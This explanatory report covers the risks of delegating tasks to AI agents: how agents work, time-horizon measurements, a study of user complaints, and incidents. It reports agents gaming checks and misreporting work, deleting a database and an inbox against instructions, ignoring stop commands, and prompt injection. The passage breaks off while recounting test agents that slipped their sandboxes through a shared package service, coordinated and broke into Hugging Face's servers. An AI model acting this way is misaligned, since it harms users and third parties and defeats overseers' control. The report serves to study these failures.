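# The risks of delegating tasks to learning AI agents, and why technology companies disagree about them

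## What it means to hand a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. Most of the tools are familiar, such as a web browser, an email account, a calendar, a payment form or a program that runs code. At the end of 2024, companies began to market these systems as the next big advance, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). Two years later, some people use them heavily. In October 2026, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was worth $2,400 at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

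Delegation means giving an agent a task together with the authority and access to act on someone's behalf.

### One task, step by step

Suppose an airline cancels a traveler's evening flight from Boston to Chicago. The traveler opens an online travel company's agent and types, "Get me there by tomorrow morning." The agent can use the traveler's airline account, email, calendar and saved payment card.

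An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot make a booking by itself. Ordinary software around it passes the request to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the results to it.

The model reads the request along with a list of the tools. It writes a rough plan to find the old booking, look for other flights, choose one and confirm. Then it writes a tool call to search for seats. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. There are two flights, one at six at no extra cost and one at nine for $140 more. The model checks the calendar and finds a meeting at ten. It books the six o'clock flight, reads the confirmation page, sends the traveler a message and stops. Mitchell and colleagues reduce this loop to two lines of code that execute the next step while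 the model judges that it should continue.

Delegation differs from automation by fixed rules because an agent receives a goal and chooses its own means. No programmer told the agent to check the calendar, for example. Mitchell and colleagues define AI agents in roughly this way, as software that can create plans to fit the context, in surroundings where the same action may not always have the same result. An airline can also rebook passengers with a fixed rule, such as "move everyone to the next flight with a free seat in the same cabin," but whoever wrote that rule can predict what it will do, including its mistakes.

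*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), makes a similar distinction. It treats delegation as more than dividing a job into pieces, because authority, responsibility and accountability move with the work. It also lists features of a task that affect how much care it needs, and two of these matter a good deal for the flight. One is how easily somebody can verify the result. The traveler can see in seconds that a booking exists, but would need to repeat the search to know whether it was a good one. The other is whether anyone can undo the action. Looking at seats changes nothing, while giving up the old seat might be final. The paper's own examples of irreversible acts include a financial trade and a deleted database.

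Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which the person who delegates a task and the person who does it want different things. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", though they point to controlled experiments in which models performed strategically on tests. An agent can be misaligned without a hidden agenda, because misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. For example, an agent is slightly misaligned if it pursues "a confirmed seat" for someone who wanted to arrive rested.

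The example involves two companies besides the airline. The developer trained the model, and the travel company, called the deployer, put the agent to work. When something goes wrong, they may well disagree about whose fault it was.

### What the model learned, and when

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text. The model learns language and many facts this way, including what an airline's confirmation page looks like.

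The next stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behavior toward whatever earns a higher score. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training changes the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. At this stage the model learns to act, for example to try another search when one fails.

Reinforcement learning depends on scoring an agent's results. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites reporting by MIT Technology Review. A grader can easily check that an agent booked a seat before noon, but it is much harder to score whether the traveler would have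 chosen that seat. A gap between what the grader checks and what the user wants leaves room for reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

The systems people sometimes call "self-learning" usually run on a model whose parameters stay fixed after release, while the text the model receives changes. That text includes a running record of the current task and, if the product has a memory feature, notes from earlier ones, such as "prefers aisle seats, hates layovers." Deleting the notes returns the agent to where it started. A developer may also train its next model on records of past tasks. The product then learns from use, but in steps, and the developer can test each new version before release.

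A developer could instead let the parameters change while the agent works. The agent would then be self-learning in the full sense, but harder to test, because a safety test of last week's version would be weaker evidence about this week's.

Handing a task to an AI agent can also mean having AI help build the next AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control of the work. Recursive self-improvement, where a system designs and develops its successor with no human involvement, would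 be a further step.

### Autonomy, permissions and authorized scope

Agents differ in how much of the work they control. Mitchell and colleagues propose a five-level scale, which the table below applies to the canceled flight.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still control | With the canceled flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything | Summarizes the airline's email |
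| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path | Sorts the case into "rebook" or "refund" |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out | Fills in the search for a new flight |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to use, when and how, and whether to go on | Which tools exist | Searches, compares, books and confirms |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Possibly nothing | Writes its own program to watch for seats and buy one |

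Control passes from people to the system as you move down the table. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks grow with it, so they want developers not to build the systems in the last row. The boundary of that row is a little unclear. The table puts any model that creates and executes new code there, which coding agents do routinely. Elsewhere in the paper, they reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can do so "beyond predefined constraints," which would exclude a coding agent that runs its programs inside a sealed test environment.

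The scale ranks designs, but the same design can be given more or less autonomy. Autonomy here means how much an agent may decide and do before a person must approve. The traveler could ask to see every option, approve only the payment, or approve nothing and read about it afterwards. All three arrangements use the same multi-step agent but differ in human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, approve, correct and stop what an agent does. Loss of control is a situation in which that ability fails altogether, and people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

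An agent's permissions are the accounts, files, tools and networks it can use. Its authorized scope is the set of actions that the person or company giving the task has allowed, which may be much narrower. The agent in the example could use the airline login and saved card to buy a first-class ticket to Tokyo, and it could read ten years of email. The traveler allowed neither, and very likely never thought to forbid them.

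Software can enforce an agent's permissions. For example, an agent without the card number cannot make a purchase. Containment enforces permissions through technical limits on what an agent can reach, such as an isolated test environment (a sandbox). Authorized scope is harder to enforce because much of it is unstated, and the model has to infer it from a one-line request and general knowledge of what travelers tend to want. A confusing or malicious web page can also interfere with that inference. In prompt injection, someone places text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction.

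A more capable agent is not necessarily better at inferring what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but an agent with this weakness could do very well on a test of skill and still act outside its authorized scope.

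### How long the tasks have become

Rebooking a flight takes a person perhaps twenty minutes, but agents now take on much longer jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of this, METR's time horizon. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it, not by how long the agent works. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

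To find the number, METR has people with relevant expertise do a set of software tasks and times them. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and, to keep the arithmetic easy, set β to 1. A four-hour task gives 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. The 80% horizon is then four hours, a quarter of the 50% figure. Someone who delegates real work will usually care more about the four than the sixteen, and for an irreversible action even 80% is poor.

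In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a minimum of 16 hours at 50% and at 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it then had, so the larger figure is a floor. (The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model 4 hours at 80%.)

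METR has since added longer tasks. The full title of its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." Press coverage of the headline figure is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It seems best to treat the one-week figure as provisional.

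METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those timings as large as the ordinary spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR's harder tasks went to stronger human testers, which could change the doubling time as well.

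The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

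A bigger reservation is that METR's chart covered only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, and did not measure how many jobs AI could displace. For the November update, METR tested models on some work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

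Results from inside companies are also lower. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This progress is fast, but the rates suggest a 50% horizon of only a few hours for that work. Success also varies widely by type of task, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favor, and 9 minutes at Google.

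Part of that gap arises because an expert inside a company may do a task up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled testers, so the same task is labeled as shorter. Naam's discrepancies are larger, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, but he compares the company data with horizons projected from a general capability index, and the multiples depend on that projection. He is probably still right about the direction of the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for an employee.

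### Where opinion divides

People in and around the industry draw different conclusions from this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the leading laboratories to slow development together. According to The Indian Express, his supporters include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, while those who disagree include Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump. Others think containment and monitoring are enough. Critics such as Mitchell and colleagues would limit agents' autonomy and hold companies responsible. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) object that talk of "rogue" models shifts a company's responsibility onto its product. The businesses that deploy agents have their own view, which starts from the work they need done.

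The dispute is about whether the incidents of 2026 show a tendency in agents or faults in testing, whether people can supervise what agents do, and how much commercial interests explain companies' positions.

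## How delegated tasks go wrong and what harm follows

A delegated task can go wrong even when nothing breaks. If the traveler in the last section would gladly have paid $140 for more sleep, the agent that booked the six o'clock flight did what the traveler asked but still made the wrong choice. Failures like this rarely reach the news, but complaints on Reddit are a good record of them.

### What users complain about

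For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums on AI tools, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They were looking for delegation failures, in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations about how to carry out the task. An agent that reports a fix it never made counts as a delegation failure, but one that tries to fix a program and fails does not.

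The team read posts until it had 120 that described such a failure, and built a list of categories from them. A language model then searched samples of the collection for categories the team had missed, and labeled every post. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The team checked the model against two people who had labeled 95 posts by hand. About 95% of the model's labels were correct, but it missed roughly a third of the failures. Mittal and colleagues sorted their 23 categories into seven groups, which the table shows with examples from users' accounts.

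| Kind of failure | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or money, or stopping early | 29.0% | Runs in a loop long after progress has stopped |
| Ignoring instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | Gets approval for a plan, then does something else |
| Giving a false account | 17.3% | Reports updating 15 files after updating 14 |
| Misjudging how much it may do alone | 15.7% | Rewrites a document when the user wanted advice |
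| Flattery, overconfidence and the like | 6.8% | Agrees with all feedback |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Gives out the names of restaurant customers |
| Passing the check and missing the point | 1.9% | Closes support tickets before customers confirm a fix |

These are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail. People post about what surprised or annoyed them, and they can't post about failures they didn't notice. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. Each user judged five categories, so only 14 to 17 people judged each category. A failure's rank among the Reddit complaints was unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. For example, 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, a failure that makes up 1.4% of the complaints.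 Users' unprompted memories were also a poor guide, since only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure before seeing the scenarios.

Over the 18 months, complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the total, while the share about wasted resources rose. The researchers tentatively suggest that models got better at following instructions and users responded by handing over bigger tasks.

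### The causes, one by one

The simplest cause is an underspecified request. One Reddit user wanted an agent to stay in an advisory role, but it started rewriting the text. Another spent a long time reviewing a plan that included a new email service, although the project already had one. A request that covered every possibility could take as long to write as the task takes to do, so vagueness isn't always the user's fault. The agent could ask more questions instead, but some users complain about agents that keep asking when they should get on with the task. Complaints about agents that took a serious step without asking were more than three times as common, though, at 276 against 81.

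Reward hacking is different because the goal is explicit and wrong. A company measured its customer support agent on how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were solved. Another user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. A longer request does not help much if the score still measures the wrong thing. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme hypothetical in which a factory's quality-control agent labels every item defective to maximize its detection score and halts production. The reports from users and companies are better evidence of the behavior than of its cause, because a user who sees a skipped test can't tell whether the behavior came from training or from the wording of the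 request.

Some failures do serious damage only because the agent's permissions are wider than its task requires. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, describes one at PocketOS, a company that makes car rental software. A coding agent used for system support deleted a company database in nine seconds while the founder, Jeremy Crane, watched and could do nothing. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but its permissions still allowed it to delete the data. When Crane asked why it had done so, it replied that it had "violated every principle" it was given. This reply is good evidence that the rules were in the model's input, but much weaker evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model generated the explanation after the event.

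Companies sometimes attribute an agent's failure entirely to its permissions. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had disrupted a system in the company's cloud service for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon answered that the problem was a misconfigured role (roughly, the wrong set of permissions) and that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused it. Amazon may be right, but the agent could still have made a bad choice, because broad permissions allow a harmful action without determining whether the agent takes it.

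In prompt injection, an outsider supplies the bad instruction. Suppose a dishonest ticket seller adds a line to its web page telling any AI agent that reads it to buy the most expensive fare. When a traveler's agent opens the page, the model may follow that line instead of the traveler's request. The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only search may return a bad recommendation, whereas one with access to a saved card and ten years of email could lose the traveler's money or expose private emails. None of the 23 categories from Reddit is prompt injection, perhaps because users see what the agent did but not the text that caused it.

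An agent can also start with the right instruction and lose it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a long task approaches that limit, the surrounding software may replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it.

An agent seems to have lost an instruction from Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research." In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction. It started deleting emails. The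 programmer and blogger Willison reproduced the exchange, in which she ordered it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it carried on. She then ran to the computer to shut it down.

Accounts of the loss differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also a little uncertain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wrote that she might have missed one.

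Compaction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why three new messages failed to stop it. The agent may have written a command that would repeat until all the old email was cleared, and such a command can keep running whatever the user types. Yue relied on a written instruction as her safeguard, but read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions even if the agent lost that instruction. Her test could not have revealed the problem because the test inbox was too small to cause it.

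The last cause is interaction between agents. Suppose the airline's agent moves the traveler to the nine o'clock flight just after the traveler's agent has booked the six o'clock. Each agent then finds a duplicate booking and cancels the one it did not make, so the traveler has no seat even though both agents followed sensible instructions. La Malfa and colleagues describe the general problem as agents taking conflicting actions because nobody gave them rules for coordinating. An agent that divides its work among sub-agents can also give them more permissions than they need. There is still little evidence from ordinary use. Only 42 of the 6,623 failures reported on Reddit involved sub-agents, and La Malfa and colleagues' examples are mostly hypothetical.

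### Small errors in long tasks

A cause that rarely operates on any one step can still ruin a long task. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that nobody repairs an error. Then a task of n steps succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

Over 100 steps, P is about 37% with p = 0.99 and about 90% with p = 0.999. To succeed on 80% of 100-step tasks, the agent needs p = 0.8^(1/100), or about 0.9978, which is roughly one error in 450 steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy per step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. By this formula, it would finish all 20 steps without an error 36% of the time.

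The formula also helps explain why the 80% time horizons in the last section are much shorter than the 50% horizons. At p = 0.99, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task and an 80% chance of completing a 22-step task.

Real agents do better than this when they notice and repair their own mistakes. Let c be the chance that the agent catches an error and fully repairs it before going on. The chance that a step ends well is then

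p′ = p + (1 − p)c

If an agent gets 99% of its steps right (p = 0.99) and repairs half of its errors (c = 0.5), p′ is 0.995, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the chance is 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. To have an 80% chance, it needs to repair about 78% of its errors.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the same agent repairs 90% of its errors but wrongly "corrects" one good step in 200, its chance of completing the 100 steps falls from 90% to about 55%.

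Self-correction works best when the agent can see the result and undo it. Bret Greenstein, the chief AI officer of the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman about an agent that arranged for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes. It agreed on a time by email, then watched his doorbell camera to confirm the pickup. If nobody had come, it could have emailed again. The PocketOS agent had effectively no way to correct its error, because noticing that the database was gone did not restore it.

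Independence is the less reliable assumption, and it can fail in two directions. An early misunderstanding may spoil every later step. An agent that misreads the date of the ten o'clock meeting may search, compare and book correctly, but for the wrong day. Its checks may also fail because they start from the same wrong date. Errors can also cluster in certain tasks, leaving the rest without errors. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right in the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks rather than the 37% the formula gives. The formula shows how quickly small errors add up, but it shouldn't be treated as a forecast for any particular agent.

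### Harm to the person who delegates

The user is often the first to suffer. Besides the inbox and database cases, ICAEW describes a photographer in Greece, identified only as Tassos M., who asked Google's Antigravity agent to sort his files. The agent deleted everything on a hard drive. Users can also lose money, less noticeably, when an agent keeps running without making progress. One Reddit user's agent got stuck in a loop and produced 64 apologies and 294 attempts to stop itself, and 11 of 17 people in the survey had seen an agent keep running without making progress. Loss of privacy seems rarer, or harder to see, as only 1 of 14 people had known an agent to expose information.

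The survey participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61. They rated bypassing a security control, for instance, as both severe and hard to notice. Many of the ratings came from people imagining the failure, and some may have judged it severe because they imagined it going unnoticed.

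People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than other participants did, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that they could handle it. The sample may also explain the result, because Mittal and colleagues recruited heavy users of agents, which would have excluded anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure.

The users' remedies are also a bit worrying. The most common was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term measures they described. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to think of restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned toward better instructions and more checking by hand. Changing instructions is easy and helps when a request is vague, but it would not have helped Yue, whose instruction was clear but was later lost.

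### Harm to third parties

An agent can harm people who never chose to use it. Examples include the customers whose tickets were closed with their problems unsolved, and the diners whose names and reservation times an agent gave to a stranger. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, told Goldman that a mistake by his company's security agents could block legitimate customers or let an attacker into the network.

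Agents can also produce false reports that strangers have to check. After the maintainers of the programming language PHP fixed two security flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online that did not work. Most were probably AI-generated, and the security community had to examine each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Experts must spend time dismissing each false report, even though it takes little effort to make. The next section describes the most serious harm to third parties in 2026, which was intrusion into other organizations' computers, in some cases by the AI laboratories' own agents.

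Agents can also harm third parties by doing exactly what their users want. On November 16, 2026, Google reported that it had found an automated attack system in which several AI agents work together, and whose operators apparently write Russian. Data on the operators' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the attack as running "end-to-end" without a person, but the words it quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting flaws. Criminals and spies are trying similar tools elsewhere. The FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had been using one openly available tool since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare and energy, among others. Google's analysts said that such tools "trade stealth for velocity"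 (quoted in Help Net Security) and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The analysts expect the tools to become stealthier and more sophisticated.

### Harm to workers

Workers may lose skills gradually, which makes the harm hard to find in incident records, so La Malfa and colleagues tried to anticipate it. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. For each task, they had the language model GPT-4o mini write up to five scenarios in which an agent causes harm. The model produced 8,356 scenarios and labeled each one's severity and whether the agent assists or replaces a worker.

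The researchers then asked 45 workers from ten occupations to rate the plausibility of a sample of scenarios about their own jobs, and the average rating was 4.03 out of 5. The researchers combined the scenarios with 222 recorded incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with live agents to build a classification of 15 categories.

Erroneous actions were the largest category, at 30.6% of the generated scenarios, and the model had labeled 88% of them high or critical in severity. In about 70% of them, a worker was using the agent as an assistant. The agent invented facts in only 0.7% of all scenarios. More often, it misread a situation or gave bad advice, and the worker acted on it.

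Fading skills came second, at 21.3%. In 97% of these scenarios, the agent assisted the worker, which many people regard as the safer arrangement. Most described workers who stopped questioning the agent's output, rather than workers who forgot how to do the job. When the agent replaced the worker, the harm fell mainly on the organization, as financial losses or failed operations. Workers in those scenarios sometimes lost their jobs, but job losses made up only 1% of the total.

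These percentages describe what one language model wrote, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that they are not estimates of how often the harms occur. The method may also have shaped the results. The model was prompted to consider how people interact with agents, so it isn't surprising that so many of its scenarios involve that. It wrote no scenarios about geopolitical and security risks, a category that exists only because the recorded incidents required it. This is a large gap, because criminals were running their own agents that year.

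The study didn't measure anyone's skills either. The idea that skills fade with delegation is still plausible, and much older than AI agents. La Malfa and colleagues trace it to Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, which warned that people stop practicing the skills they would need if a reliable system failed. The practical difficulty is that users learn not to check an agent that is almost always right.

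Workers can also be blamed for decisions they do not control. A claims handler who approves an agent's recommendations is formally responsible for them, but may have too many to review properly. La Malfa and colleagues describe cases in which responsibility is spread so widely across a system that workers can neither understand nor contest its decisions.

In the incidents above, the blame also fell on whoever had set up the agent or trusted it. Yue called hers a "rookie mistake," Tassos M. said he was partly to blame for trusting the agent, and Amazon pointed to a misconfigured role. This may be partly fair, but Yue works on AI safety and couldn't say afterwards whether she had missed an instruction. An ordinary office worker would be even less likely to know. Legal liability is a separate question, and it worries the companies that deploy agents.

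### Harm to society

Some harms appear only when many people delegate to the same few models. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have an employee who has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. On average, ten companies are affected each day, and the other 990 can keep working and help repair the damage. If all 1,000 instead use agents built on one model, and something triggers a fault in that model on 1% of days, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 companies fail together about one day in every 100. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of trading agents that react to each other, amplify a wrong signal and disrupt a market.

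Loss of control would be an even larger harm. Researchers have no past catastrophes of this kind from which to calculate a rate, so they ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers AI in general rather than agents alone. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

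The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments make no additional effort to reduce them.

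| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics (a race to release AI) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

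The averages are so close that the order within the table means very little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. When they assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. For misalignment, the risk most closely related to delegation, the estimate fell by 8 percentage points to 9% under the same assumption.

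Combining the 18 figures would be a mistake because, as Saeri and colleagues caution, the catastrophes are probably correlated. A race to release AI, for instance, would make several of the others more likely. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but the experts did not estimate this.

The definition of catastrophic is also very broad. If $100 billion in losses is as bad as a million deaths, then each life is worth $100,000, far below the figures governments commonly use. A wave of fraud could therefore count as a catastrophe alongside a pandemic. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. If one expert gave fraud a 10% chance of catastrophe and another gave engineered weapons the same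 chance, they might have been picturing events of very different sizes.

The experts' numbers may be unreliable. The experts were specialists in AI risk with no particular record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some had volunteered for the study, which may have attracted people who were already worried. They rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The figures show that many informed people take these outcomes seriously, but they can't show that the true chance is 20% rather than 2%.

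The experts agreed more about who is exposed. For nearly all the risks, they judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They finished in November 2025, so they did not have the incidents of 2026 as evidence.

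## What agents did outside their instructions in 2026

The agents described in the last section mostly harmed the people who used them. In 2026, AI developers also learned that their agents had broken into the computers of organizations that had no part in the task. The worst of these intrusions happened during safety tests. Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can attack software, and they turn off some safeguards to see its full ability. The safety of outside organizations then depends on keeping the model inside the test environment.

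The largest known case started in a test at OpenAI and ended inside Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report about it on August 26, 2026. The same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the findings of three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They had spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did.

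### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag." The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that the agent would fail if it used anything else.

Some of the tasks have no solution. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that an attacker couldn't use the intended flaw in 30 to 40% of the target programs. They didn't plan this, as it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

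Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved before.

When a task was impossible, OpenAI's agents rarely gave up and reported that, which would have been the sensible response. OpenAI had trained the main model in the incident to persist and to collaborate with other agents. It was an internal research model that the company never intended to release, and METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The rest ran, without the usual safeguards, on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

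### How isolated agents began to cooperate

Each agent worked in its own sandbox and had no approved way to contact the others. But many of the sandboxes shared one internal service that supplied software packages. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in this service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and started to write their own, using the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had used it to share ways of reaching the internet, which most of them had no permission to use.

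OpenAI accidentally erased the board in early July when it rebuilt the service after an outage. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had judged its task impossible started a new board with a request for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by July 13 roughly 1,200 of them had used the board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

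The agents soon divided the work. One took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work from that agent, directly or through others. The agents also had rules for putting shared work on hold, but some ignored them. One agent complained on the board that others had blocked its queue and ignored its requests to pause.

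Some agents risked their own results to gather information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and urged them to run experiments that could make them fail. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, but agreed to end its run early after others pressed it. It wrote "Sacrifice rational" in its chain of thought, the text that a model generates before it acts.

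### What the agents reached

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next morning agents obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they could run their own commands there. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. About 700 agents took part overall.

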